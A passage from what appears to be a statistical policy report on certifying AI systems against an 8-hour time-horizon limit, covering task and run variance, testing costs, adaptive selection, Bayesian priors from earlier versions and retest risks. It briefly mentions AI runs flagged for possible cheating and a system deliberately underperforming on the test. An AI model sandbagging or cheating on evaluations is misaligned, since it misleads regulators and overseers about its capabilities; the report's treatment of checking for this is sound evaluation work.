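That developer's lawful alternative is to pay for a test precise enough to show that the system's time horizon is below 8 hours. It can gain the extra precision by adding new task families, more tasks in the existing families, or more runs of the same tasks. More runs are usually the cheapest of these, but they add the least precision.

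### Three sources of error

Suppose the test has F families with m tasks each, and the system attempts each task n times. If the families are independent, the standard error of the measured horizon, in doublings, is roughly given by

standard error² = V_family / F + V_task / (F × m) + V_run / (F × m × n)

V_family measures how much results vary between families when the tasks are equally long. V_task measures the variation between tasks in the same family, and V_run measures the variation between attempts at the same task. Adding runs shrinks only the V_run term, adding tasks to existing families shrinks the V_task and V_run terms, and adding families shrinks all three.

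The invented test has a standard error of 0.51, which is 0.26 when squared. Suppose that families contribute 0.13 of this, tasks 0.11 and runs 0.02. The split is only an illustration, but it shows how unequal the options are:

| Change to the test | Standard error, in doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Twice as many runs per task | 0.50 |
| Unlimited runs per task | 0.49 |
| Twice as many tasks in each family | 0.44 |
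| Twice as many families | 0.36 |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula without families. In its example, which uses 400 runs in total, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run 4 times each than with 10 tasks run 40 times each. The example assumes five times as much variance between tasks as between runs, a higher ratio than any the paper measured. With equal variances, the reduction would still be 65%.

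### What repeat runs are worth

If any two runs at the same task have a correlation of r, then n runs carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective runs = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When the correlation between runs of the same task is r = 0.7, eight runs give as much information as about 1.4 independent runs, and six give as much as about 1.3. An unlimited number would give only as much as 1/r, or 1.43. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six.

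In METR's data, a system's runs at the same task are strongly correlated. Nguyen and Fithian looked at each system's full set of runs at each task and found that 83% of these sets were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. If the runs were independent and the fitted success curves were right, about 60% would be unanimous.

Much of the expected 60% comes from tasks that are very easy or very hard for the system, so the gap between expected and observed agreement is larger near the horizon. Six independent runs with an even chance of success would all agree only 3% of the time, but GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If the chance of success varies between tasks according to a beta distribution (a flexible curve for probabilities), that share implies an r of about 0.7.

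### Recent measurements of run-to-run variation

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. But each run was a single answer, and the researchers used a setting that makes models fairly consistent, so AI agents that work for hours may vary more.

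Mustahsan and colleagues tested agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 runs per question. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time, with a correlation r of 0.30 between its runs. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with an r of 0.63. A tester therefore can't assume that a new system has the same r as an old one. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating r from a pilot with two or three runs per task, because with only one run per task a tester can't separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts.

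The largest of these studies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings ten times on the full set, for 60,000 runs. Within each group of ten repeats, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the models' deliberate randomness did not remove the variation.

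Their scores allow a rough estimate of r. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repetitions. If each repetition had also used new tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. Runs therefore account for about half the variance, so r is about 0.5. For a stronger agent that solved 63.5%, the same calculation gives an r of 0.74.

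Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two attempts at the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of the text, and small early differences can lead to different strategies. They expect longer tasks to amplify this. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work with business software, the same model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. If 8-hour tasks behave like this, r will be lower and repeat runs more useful than METR's data suggest.

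Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure for run-to-run noise in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They ran an agent 18,240 times in hundreds of configurations and attributed about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. That figure does not estimate r, because it compares repetition with changes to the agent's setup on just four tasks. The study is more useful as a reason to fix the configuration before testing, since the information given to the agent affected its score more than the model's size did.

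METR measured the same systems again after moving to new software, which is the closest thing to a repeated horizon test. On the original tasks, o3's horizon went from 94 minutes to 78, and GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The differences across the five systems compared on those tasks imply an error of about 0.26 doublings in a single measurement. The differences across the three systems compared on the larger task set imply about 0.11. Both figures include the effect of the software change as well as variation between runs, but even the larger one would account for only a quarter of the invented test's squared error.

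### How many families an 80% chance takes

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance that its system passes the upper-bound rule at 95% confidence. The true horizon must then be 2.49 standard errors below the limit, of which 1.645 are for the confidence and 0.84 for the power. If 80 families give a standard error of 0.51, the number needed for a true horizon of h hours is

F = 80 × (0.51 × 2.49 / log₂(8 / h))²

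METR puts a full evaluation at about 1,000 runs. Scaling that up in proportion gives the last column:

| True horizon | Standard error needed | Families | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.40 | 130 | 1,600 |
| 5 hours | 0.27 | 280 | 3,500 |
| 6 hours | 0.17 | 750 | 9,400 |
| 7 hours | 0.08 | 3,500 | 44,000 |
| 7.5 hours | 0.04 | 15,000 | 190,000 |

The numbers grow so quickly because halving a system's distance from the limit, measured in doublings, quadruples the number of families needed. The developer has to guess this distance before it pays for the test. If it buys 750 families because it thinks the horizon is 6 hours, but the horizon is actually 7 hours, the system has only a 31% chance of passing.

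A METR researcher uses the same square-root scaling in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST supplies most of METR's longer tasks). The most important assumption is that new task families are as informative as the old ones, which requires a similar mix of lengths, equally reliable human times and results that are independent of the existing families. Someone who had to write 670 new families would probably start producing variations on earlier ones, and each variation would add less information than the formula assumes.

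The contributor's experience also casts doubt on the human times. Nobody completed the contributor's task under METR's test conditions, so METR had to estimate its length, mainly from the hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the playtester both earned more if that number was higher. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The contributor says both were honest, but estimating the length of hundreds of new tasks this way could add a shared error that the formula leaves out.

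### Using only tasks near the limit

Many of METR's tasks are so short that they add almost nothing to a verdict on an 8-hour limit. On the success curve used earlier, a system with a 6-hour horizon almost always passes a one-minute task, so that task is about 2% as informative as a 6-hour task. A 15-minute task is 23% as informative, and a one-hour task is 58% as informative.

A tester could instead use only 8-hour tasks, each from a different family, and ask whether the system passes fewer than half of them. Near the horizon, the success rate changes by about 15 percentage points per doubling of task length. With six runs per task and an r of 0.7, 32 such tasks would give a standard error of 0.51 doublings, the same as the 80 mixed families. A clear verdict on a 6-hour system would take about 300 of these tasks, rather than 750 mixed families.

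A less extreme option is the filter in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which keeps tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. For the invented system, those are tasks of about 2 hours 15 minutes to 16 hours. The filter works only if a benchmark has enough tasks of medium difficulty. METR's January set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, so most of the 300 would have to be new.

The main risk is an error in the human times. If the 8-hour tasks really took people 6 hours, a 6-hour system would pass half of them and appear to be exactly at the limit. Testing at a single length would also miss early signs of trouble, such as a tool that fails at random, so the tester should keep some shorter tasks to catch them.

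### What tasks and runs cost

Human time is the largest expense. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, or baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. Nearly all of those hours went to the 558 attempts at longer tasks, of which only 286 succeeded. The METR researcher who commented on the contributor's post says METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, not counting infrastructure and task bounties. Dividing the dollars by the hours gives roughly $60 an hour, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same attempts.

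Writing the tasks also takes time. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 175 office tasks, took 3,000 person-hours to create, or about 17 hours per task. An 8-hour task would probably take longer to write.

METR gives no dollar figure for AI runs. In its comparison of scaffolds, it allowed Claude Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per run. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, a run that used all of them would cost $40. The runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' study averaged about 430,000 tokens, or about $2 each at the same price, but the tasks were shorter. An agent that rereads its earlier work at every step can cost much more, because providers may charge for the same text each time.

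With these inputs, a new 8-hour task costs about $2,900:

- four human attempts of 8 hours each, at $60 an hour: $1,900
- 17 hours of writing at the same rate: $1,000

Six runs add up to $240. The total for an 80% chance of passing is then:

| True horizon | New 8-hour tasks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50 | $160,000 |
| 5 hours | 110 | $350,000 |
| 6 hours | 300 | $940,000 |
| 7 hours | 1,400 | $4.4 million |

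These rough estimates leave out staff, infrastructure and abandoned tasks, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. For comparison, expanding METR's mixed set to 750 families would take about 29,000 hours of human attempts, or $1.7 million, excluding the work of writing the tasks.

Zhou and colleagues provide a formula for the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for the money:

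best number of runs = √( ((1 − r) / r) × cost of a task / cost of a run )

If r is 0.7, a task costs $2,900 and a run costs $40, the cheapest design uses about 5.6 runs per task, which supports METR's choice of six. The exact number matters little. With three runs per task, the tester would need slightly more tasks, which would raise the cost of testing a 6-hour system by only about 3%.

Time may be a tighter constraint than money. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review the runs flagged for possible cheating. Making new tasks takes much longer, and a METR researcher says there was not enough time to build 170 high-quality private tasks for the original paper. If a set of 8-hour tasks took a year to build, time horizons would double three times in that year at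 the recent pace of progress, and the leading systems might pass nearly all of the tasks by the time they were ready.

A public task bank would spread the cost over many certificates. Once 300 tasks with human completion times exist, testing another system costs about $72,000 for 1,800 runs, plus the cost of reviewing those runs. The tasks would have to stay secret, and every developer that gained access to them during a test could weaken that secrecy.

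### Choosing tasks as the test proceeds

Adaptive selection uses each result to pick the next task, much as a computerised school exam gives harder questions to pupils who do well. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes the usual procedure. It starts with a model of each task's difficulty, fitted to other systems' results, and a rough estimate of the new system's ability. The next task is the one with the highest value of

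a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the system's estimated chance of success, and a is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. This quantity is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information a result gives about the system's ability. The tester runs the task, updates the estimate and repeats.

These methods moderately reduce the number of tasks needed. In *SecProbe* (2026), a security benchmark for programming agents, adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to reach a target error, compared with 181 for random selection and 194 for a fixed order. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) starts with a prediction based on the agent's model and scaffold, and this prediction is as accurate as testing the agent on about ten random tasks. A certifier should be wary of using it, because the verdict on a new system would then depend partly on the results of other systems.

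Adaptive selection can also produce a poor set of tasks. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that maximising information alone tends to select very hard tasks that resemble one another, so it groups tasks by difficulty and selects some from each group. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a method based on item-response theory had an average error of 8.08 percentage points with 32 tasks, compared with 5.08 for random selection within difficulty groups. The item-response model was trained on data from only eight other agents, and a certifier of frontier systems may not have data from many more.

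For a time-horizon limit, the larger problem is that adaptive selection saves runs, but most of the money goes on tasks. The task bank has to be built before the test can choose from it, and choosing adaptively among 80 task families can't provide more information than running all of them.

### Pairing and a shared slope

Pairing the new system with a reference system reduces the number of tasks needed only if the errors in their horizon estimates are strongly correlated. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete, and they report that errors in the models' horizons are also highly correlated. If the horizon errors had that same correlation, and each system's horizon had a standard error of 0.51, the ratio between the horizons would have a standard error of 0.37. With a correlation below 0.5, the ratio would be less precise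 than the estimate of the new system's horizon alone.

Pairing helps less than it seems to when the limit is set in hours, because the reference system's horizon must also be measured very precisely. Reducing its standard error to 0.1 would take about 2,100 families, and a tester with that many could run the new system on them instead. Pairing reduces the number of families much more if the law defines the limit as the ability of a named reference system. The reference then adds no separate error, and the number of families needed for a system 0.42 doublings below it falls from 750 to about 400. The legislature would have to give up a limit in hours and keep the reference system available for as long as the rule applied.

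A shared slope, which predicted best in Barry's comparison, costs nothing to adopt, but it is risky if most of the evidence comes from short tasks. If a system passes 82.5% of one-hour tasks, its estimated horizon is 6 hours with a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, but 8.6 hours with a slope of 0.5. The same change would move an estimate based on 8-hour tasks only from 6 hours to about 5.7, so a shared slope is much safer when the tasks are close to the limit.

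### A limit tied to a fixed set of tasks

All these sample sizes assume that the rule covers a kind of task and that the tester has only a sample of those tasks. If the rule instead defines the horizon by one fixed set of tasks, the choice of tasks no longer adds error, and only the variation between runs remains. Under the split used at the start of this section, the standard error then falls from 0.51 to 0.14 doublings, and a 6-hour system has about a 90% chance of passing with no new tasks.

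Zhou and colleagues show that treating every run as independent makes the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine repetitions are typically enough to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified. That number also applies to a fixed set, so detecting the improvement there does not mean it would appear on other software problems.

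A legislature could reasonably choose a fixed set of tasks to make verdicts cheap and repeatable. But it would then be regulating scores on those tasks, and the extra precision would not make the tasks more representative of dangerous abilities.

### When more tasks stop helping

If uncertainty about the scaffold and the human times exceeds the 0.17 doublings allowed for a 6-hour system, no number of tasks will give that system an 80% chance of passing. With the systematic standard error of 0.5 doublings used earlier, its chance would be 21% even with unlimited tasks. In the invented test, its chance is 20% without any systematic error included.

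A practical rule is to stop adding tasks once the sampling error is half the systematic error, because further sampling can then reduce the total error by only about a tenth. If the systematic error is 0.5 doublings, the tester reaches that point at about 330 mixed families. The remaining money would be better spent on a second scaffold or on having new people time existing tasks.

The same applies to tests that use AI models as judges, which may become more common as benchmarks include open-ended work. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates the error that arises when a judge favours or penalises a particular system. Using more judges, rather than more test items, reduces that error. If a single judge consistently marked the invented system too harshly, a test with 3,500 families would produce a very narrow interval around a horizon that was too short.

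## Using results from earlier versions

Testers usually have some evidence about a new AI system before they measure its time horizon. They may have measured the horizons of the developer's previous version and of rival systems, and the new system may already have scores on other benchmarks. If the previous version had a horizon of 5 hours, the next one is unlikely to have a horizon of 10 minutes or 100 hours. Using this evidence takes far less work than writing hundreds of new tasks, but it can mislead the tester.

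A tester can use Bayesian statistics to include results from earlier versions. The tester states a prior, a probability distribution for the horizon before the test, and combines it with the test result to get a posterior, the distribution after the test. The invented system's 21% chance of being above the 8-hour limit was calculated with a flat prior, which ignores the developer's previous release.

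### A predecessor that measured 5 hours

Suppose that the invented system's predecessor measured 5 hours four months ago, with the same standard error of 0.51 doublings. The trend adds one doubling in four months, give or take 0.5 doublings for any particular system. The tester can combine this with the new reading of 6 hours by hand:

1. Double the predecessor's 5 hours, which centres the prior on 10 hours.
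2. Combine the uncertainty in the predecessor's horizon with the uncertainty in the gain: √(0.51² + 0.5²) = 0.71 doublings.
3. Work out the weight of the prior. The more precise source gets more weight, so the prior's share is 0.51² / (0.51² + 0.71²) = 0.34.
4. Move the reading that fraction of the way towards the prior. On the doubling scale, 6 hours is 2.585 and 10 hours is 3.322, so the combined estimate is 2.585 + 0.34 × 0.737 = 2.836, or about 7.1 hours.
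5. Find the new standard error: 1 / √(1/0.51² + 1/0.71²) = 0.41 doublings.

The estimate is now only 0.4 standard errors below the 8-hour limit, so the system has about a 35% chance of being above the limit. Statisticians call the move from 6 hours to 7.1 hours shrinkage because it shrinks the distance between a noisy measurement and what the tester expected, and the move would have been larger if the measurement had been noisier.

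The one-sided 95% upper bound rises from 10.7 hours to 11.4 because the combined estimate is higher than the reading alone, which outweighs its greater precision. The system still fails a rule that requires the upper bound to be below 8 hours, and it still passes the point-estimate rule. The prior changes the verdict only for a regulator who decides by weighing the two possible mistakes and considers a false clearance between about 1.9 and 3.8 times as bad as a false classification.

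The invented "give or take 0.5" is roughly what a careful forecaster might have chosen. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. If her errors follow a normal distribution on the doubling scale, that range implies a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings over eleven and a half months. If uncertainty grows with the square root of time, the standard deviation over four months is 0.5 doublings. But by early March, she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so 0.5 may be too small.

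### When both versions attempt the same tasks

The hand calculation assumes that the error in the prior is independent of the error in the new reading. That is plausible if the two versions attempted different tasks. If they attempted the same tasks, and those happened to be too easy for AI systems, both results would be too high, and the predecessor's 5-hour result would support the new system's 6-hour result much less strongly.

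Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between pairs of models in which tasks they could complete. If the two readings' errors are equally correlated, the prior's weight falls from 0.34 to 0.18. The combined estimate is then 6.6 hours, with a 29% chance that the time horizon is above the limit. Its standard error is 0.50 doublings, hardly better than that of the new reading alone. A tester who ignored the correlation would report a standard error of 0.41 doublings when the true figure was 0.51.

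Some errors are shared even when the tasks differ. The systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would affect the predecessor, the level of the trend and the new reading. With a combined estimate of 7.1 hours, the true horizon could therefore be anywhere from 3.1 to 16.4 hours. Adding results from ten more earlier versions would narrow the interval but would not remove this error.

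Old results also become harder to compare as the test changes. When METR moved to its larger task set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed significant changes to their scaffolds. Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again in November. A regulator that wants to use a predecessor's results should therefore keep access to that system, rerun it on the current tasks, and include the correlation between the two results in the calculation.

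### What a hierarchical model shares

The trend and the typical deviation from it were simply given in the invented case. A hierarchical model estimates them from the results of many systems, at the same time as it estimates each system's horizon. A simple version, with everything in doublings, is

horizon of a new version = horizon of the last version + the developer's usual gain + a deviation for this version

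the developer's usual gain = the industry's average gain + a deviation for this developer

The amount of shrinkage depends on the spread of the deviations. The model moves a surprising reading a long way towards the expected value if a developer's versions have improved by similar amounts each time, but hardly moves it if the gains have varied widely. A developer's expected gain is close to the industry average if only two of its versions have been measured, and is based mostly on its own record if ten have.

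Tasks can have deviations too, as in the item-response model by Nguyen and Fithian. All 26 AI systems in their data contribute to the estimated difficulty of each task. The model does not include release dates, so it does not pull a system's estimated ability towards a trend over time. In Moss's Bayesian model, ability depends on the release date, with a deviation for each system, so a system released in December starts with a higher expected ability than one released in June.

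Sharing information about tasks is easier to defend in a certificate than sharing information about systems. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as difficult for AI systems as a typical task 4.7 times as long, so knowing which tasks are unusually hard helps a tester interpret a new system's successes and failures. Few people would call it unfair to grade exam questions for difficulty using earlier pupils' results. But a model like Moss's also adjusts a new system's estimate based on how earlier systems performed, which is like adjusting a pupil's mark based on what last year's class achieved.

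Moss also had to choose a shape for the trend. Four shapes, including a straight line and a curve that levels off, fit METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The choice matters less when forecasting a version due in a few months than when forecasting years ahead.

### Epoch's index and its conversion into hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per AI system. Epoch AI, a research organisation, models the expected score of a system on a benchmark as

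expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope measures how quickly a benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A system has to gain about 35 index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

Epoch uses hierarchical priors for the slopes and for the noise in each benchmark, so the estimates for a benchmark with few results also draw on data from the others. It uses wide, flat priors for capability and makes no assumptions about release date, developer or computing power. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the benefits of the Bayesian version.

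The index's uncertainty intervals look much narrower than a measured horizon's, but they leave out the error from converting index points into hours, which is necessary for applying an 8-hour limit. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so if horizons double every four months, one doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. The o1 interval is then 0.6 doublings wide, compared with 1.7 for a 90% interval in the invented test. The index intervals describe only each system's position relative to two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores Epoch fixes at 130 and 150.

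That error can be large. According to Aigazine, a news site, Epoch used index scores to predict time horizons of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, as reported by The Decoder, and 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2. Both predictions were too low by nearly a factor of two, but the one for Opus 4.5 is inside METR's wide interval, so part of the difference may be measurement noise.

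Aigazine calls the method very accurate because its R² was 0.92, so index scores accounted for 92% of the variance in measured horizons. But the remaining error could still matter for a system near a limit. If the horizons used in the fit had a standard deviation of 2 doublings, the unexplained 8% would mean a typical error of 0.57 doublings, slightly more than the sampling error of the invented test.

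### Predicting Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, a forecaster on an online forum tried to predict METR's time-horizon results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before they were published. The forecaster added four benchmarks to Epoch's data, refitted Epoch's index and related it to the measured horizons of eight recent systems. People who answered the forecaster's poll expected 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex. The model's prediction was similar for Codex but much higher for Opus, largely because of Opus's score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2.

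Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. After the forecaster added it, the model's difficulty estimate fell for ARC-AGI-2 and rose for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Codex now ranked slightly ahead of Opus, although neither system had changed and nobody had retested either.

*AGI Progress Journal* (akimakimov, 2026) recorded METR's own figures on 20 February as 14.5 hours for Opus and 6.5 for Codex, though METR's correction in March lowered Opus to about 12. The extra data had therefore made the predicted order worse. The forecaster had suspected a different problem, that Anthropic and OpenAI had published the benchmark results that flattered their models. Selective publication is a serious weakness in a prior for certification, because a developer that wanted a low prior could publish only its weak results, or none on the hardest benchmarks.

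Index-based predictions also carry over the bias of the tasks behind them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* criticizes extrapolated horizons, but these could still be accurate predictions of a score on METR's clean tasks. A rule about messier work would need a different prior.

### Systems that leave the trend

GPT-5.3-Codex is another successor that did not follow the trend. At one doubling every four months, its horizon should have been about 40% longer than that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier, but METR measured almost no difference. Opus 4.6 exceeded the trend. Its horizon was about 1.3 doublings longer than that of Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier, while the trend predicted 0.6 doublings. Measurement noise explains part of both differences from the trend.

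A leading developer's system can also have a much shorter time horizon than rival systems. METR measured 39 minutes for a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the forum user tdko noted, compared with 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. Someone using a prior based on those two rivals would have expected a horizon twice as long.

Small models are harder still to place. A distilled model, which its developer trains to imitate a larger one, may have a later release date and a higher version number than its parent but a shorter horizon. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that specialised models may get low index scores despite being very capable in their own domain, so a low score would be poor evidence that a system built for programming is below a limit on programming tasks. The expected gain also depends on which related models are chosen, because the best reasoning models,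 which work through a problem at length before they answer, have advanced by 14 index points a year, and other models by 6.

Even for an ordinary successor, the tester has to choose a rate of progress. The next table repeats the invented calculation with other expected gains, keeping the prior's standard error at 0.71 doublings:

| Expected gain over four months | Centre of the prior | Combined estimate | Chance of being above 8 hours |
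|---|---|---|---|
| No prior used | – | 6 hours | 21% |
| None, as with GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 hours | 5.6 hours | 11% |
| One doubling per 6.5 months | 7.7 hours | 6.5 hours | 24% |
| One doubling per 4 months | 10 hours | 7.1 hours | 35% |
| 1.9 doublings | 18.7 hours | 8.8 hours | 63% |

The last row shows the result if the recent pace increased again by a factor of 1.9, the acceleration The Indian Express reported in Anthropic's benchmark scores. A tester who expected that increase would put the system above the limit, even though the system's own reading was 6 hours.

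A break in the trend is hard to recognise in time, because the trend comes from the same noisy measurements. Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, since the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. A prior fitted that month would have depended heavily on one uncertain point.

### Judging a system by its relatives

A developer could accept this arithmetic and still object to the result. Two companies might submit systems with the same measured time horizon of 6 hours on the same tasks, where the first company's previous system was strong and the second company has never released one. A regulator who uses priors might refuse the first system and clear the second, so the first company's earlier success would count against it. Criminal courts restrict evidence of a defendant's past for a related reason, even when it would help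 them predict guilt.

The Bayesian reply is that the same reading means different things for the two systems. A reading of 6 hours after a 5-hour predecessor is more likely to be an unlucky underestimate than the same reading from a system about which nothing else is known. Ignoring this treats the companies alike but leads to more mistakes. The reply is convincing if the purpose is to prevent harm, but weaker if the regulator is withdrawing a certificate or imposing a penalty, because the developer should then be able to defend itself by pointing to what its own system did.

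Using priors to decide how thoroughly to test is much less controversial. If the invented system had measured 1 hour instead of 6, the result would have been 3.8 standard errors below the value predicted from its predecessor and the trend. Simple shrinkage would raise the estimate to 2.2 hours and hide the conflict. A sensible tester would first check whether the system is a small model, whether a tool broke, or whether the system was deliberately underperforming.

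### How the FDA handles borrowed evidence

Medical regulators have already faced the problem of evaluating successive versions of a product. In its 2010 guidance on Bayesian statistics for medical device trials, the FDA noted that a new device's effects are often predictable from earlier generations if the changes are minor. In January 2026, it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drugs and biological products. Both documents cover the use of earlier evidence, and companies have to justify the priors they propose.

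A new scaffold or a short round of extra training might qualify as a minor change to an AI system, but a much larger training run would not, even if the developer kept the product's name.

The FDA's device guidance also advises companies to discuss the prior with the agency before the trial and to calculate how probable their claim already is under that prior. If that probability is too high, a favourable prior can mask unfavourable results. This could also happen with a horizon limit. Suppose the developer argues that the invented system is a smaller model and should have a horizon of about 3 hours, with the same standard error of 0.71 doublings. Combining this prior with the reading of 6 hours gives an estimate of 4.7 hours and only a 3% chance of being above the limit, so the system passes at 95%.

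But under that prior, the system already had a 98% chance of being below 8 hours before anyone tested it, so it met the standard in advance and only a bad enough result could have made it fail. With this prior, any measurement up to about 6.5 hours passes, and a system exactly at the limit would pass more than one time in four, compared with one in twenty without the prior. A regulator should reject a prior that makes the claim this probable unless independent measurements support it.

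The FDA used borrowed evidence more carefully in its review of belimumab, a treatment for the autoimmune disease lupus. The trial in children had only 93 participants, and its result was favourable but inconclusive. The odds of a response were 1.49 times as high with the drug, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 3.46. The drug had already worked in adults, and FDA statisticians calculated that the adult evidence would need a weight of about 55% for the combined interval to exclude no effect. Reviewers could then discuss whether the disease and the drug's action were similar enough in children and adults to justify that much weight. The FDA approved the drug for children in 2019.

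### Discounting the prior and showing its effect

A regulator can use results from earlier versions more cautiously by discounting them. Doubling the variance of the invented prior halves its weight, which lowers the combined estimate from 7.1 hours to 6.7 and the chance that the system is above the limit from 35% to 28%. The discount could be larger for older results and for bigger changes between versions. Choosing the discount still takes judgment, so the regulator should publish a schedule of discounts before it knows whose system it will affect.

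A mixture prior makes part of the discount automatic. It combines the trend-based prior with a much wider one, perhaps with equal weight. The trend-based prior has the most influence on the estimate when the new reading is close to the trend, but when the reading is far from it, the wider prior has more influence and the estimate stays near the reading. This suits small models and sudden jumps better than a fixed discount.

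Another option is a sceptical prior, which assumes the applicant's claim is doubtful. If a developer has to prove that its system's time horizon is below 8 hours, the regulator could centre the prior at or above that limit. Favourable results from related systems then could not get a system certified if its own results were too weak. However, some safe systems would need larger tests, including small models for which a low prior would have been reasonable.

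These options give different numbers, so a certificate that uses borrowed evidence should include the result with and without it. For the invented system, the result is 7.1 hours and a 35% chance of being above the limit with the prior, and 6 hours and 21% without it. The certifier could also state, as the FDA did for belimumab, what someone would have to believe for the verdict to change. A prior as precise as the invented one would clear the system at 95% confidence only if it were centred at about 3.5 hours or lower, well below the predecessor's 5 hours. It would make the system more likely to be above the limit than below it only if it were centred above 14 hours, which would mean a gain of one and a half doublings in four months. A developer or regulator could still argue for either prior, but would have to say what about this version justified it.

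## Testing again, and testing every new version

A developer whose system narrowly fails can take the test again, which is cheaper than paying for hundreds of new tasks or arguing for a favourable prior. The developer will also release new versions, and the laboratory will probably want to measure them all with the tasks it already has. Retesting one system, testing many versions and reusing tasks can each make a certificate less reliable, but in different ways that need different remedies.

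### What repetition does to a 5% risk

If the rule requires the upper bound to be below 8 hours, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If it takes n independent tests and needs to pass only one, its chance of a false clearance is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of passing at least once is 23% after five tests and 64% after twenty. The danger comes mostly from systems close to the limit. With the invented test's standard error of 0.51 doublings, a system with a true horizon of 12 hours has about a 5% chance of passing at least one of twenty tests. A system with a true horizon of 6 hours, which should pass, has a 20% chance of passing a single test and a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. Banning retests would therefore hurt many developers whose systems are below the limit.

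These figures assume new, unrelated tasks each time. If the laboratory reruns the same tasks, most of the error repeats. In the illustrative split of the invented test's squared error, the choice of families and tasks accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26, so the errors in two evaluations with the same tasks have a correlation of 0.92. The chance of at least one false clearance is then about 9% after five tests and 12% after twenty. For the same reason, passing five times on the same tasks is only slightly more reassuring than passing once.

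Testing many versions on one task set creates a different risk, which is that several will wrongly pass together. Between 3 February and 8 May 2026, METR added eight models to its results page, four of them from OpenAI, when it had a single standard task set. Suppose twenty versions are exactly at the limit and each takes one test. On average, one wrongly passes, whether or not they share tasks. The chance of at least one false clearance is 64% with separate tasks and about 23% with shared tasks, if the correlation between the errors is 0.73. But when false clearances do occur with shared tasks, there are more than four on average. If the task set gave readings 0.84 doublings too low, half of all systems at the limit would pass.

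The usual statistical correction is to divide the permitted risk by the number of tests. With twenty versions, the permitted risk for each would fall from 5% to 0.25%, and the passing line would fall from 4.5 hours to 3. This is hard to justify when the versions come from different companies, because a developer's chance of passing would depend on how many others had applied. It makes more sense when one developer submits twenty slightly different copies of a model and plans to release whichever passes. The regulator could treat those copies as one system and pool their results. For unrelated versions, the regulator would do better to measure some of them again with tasks that other people wrote, because a stricter passing line does not correct for a task set that gives low readings.

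### Pooling the results and planning the looks

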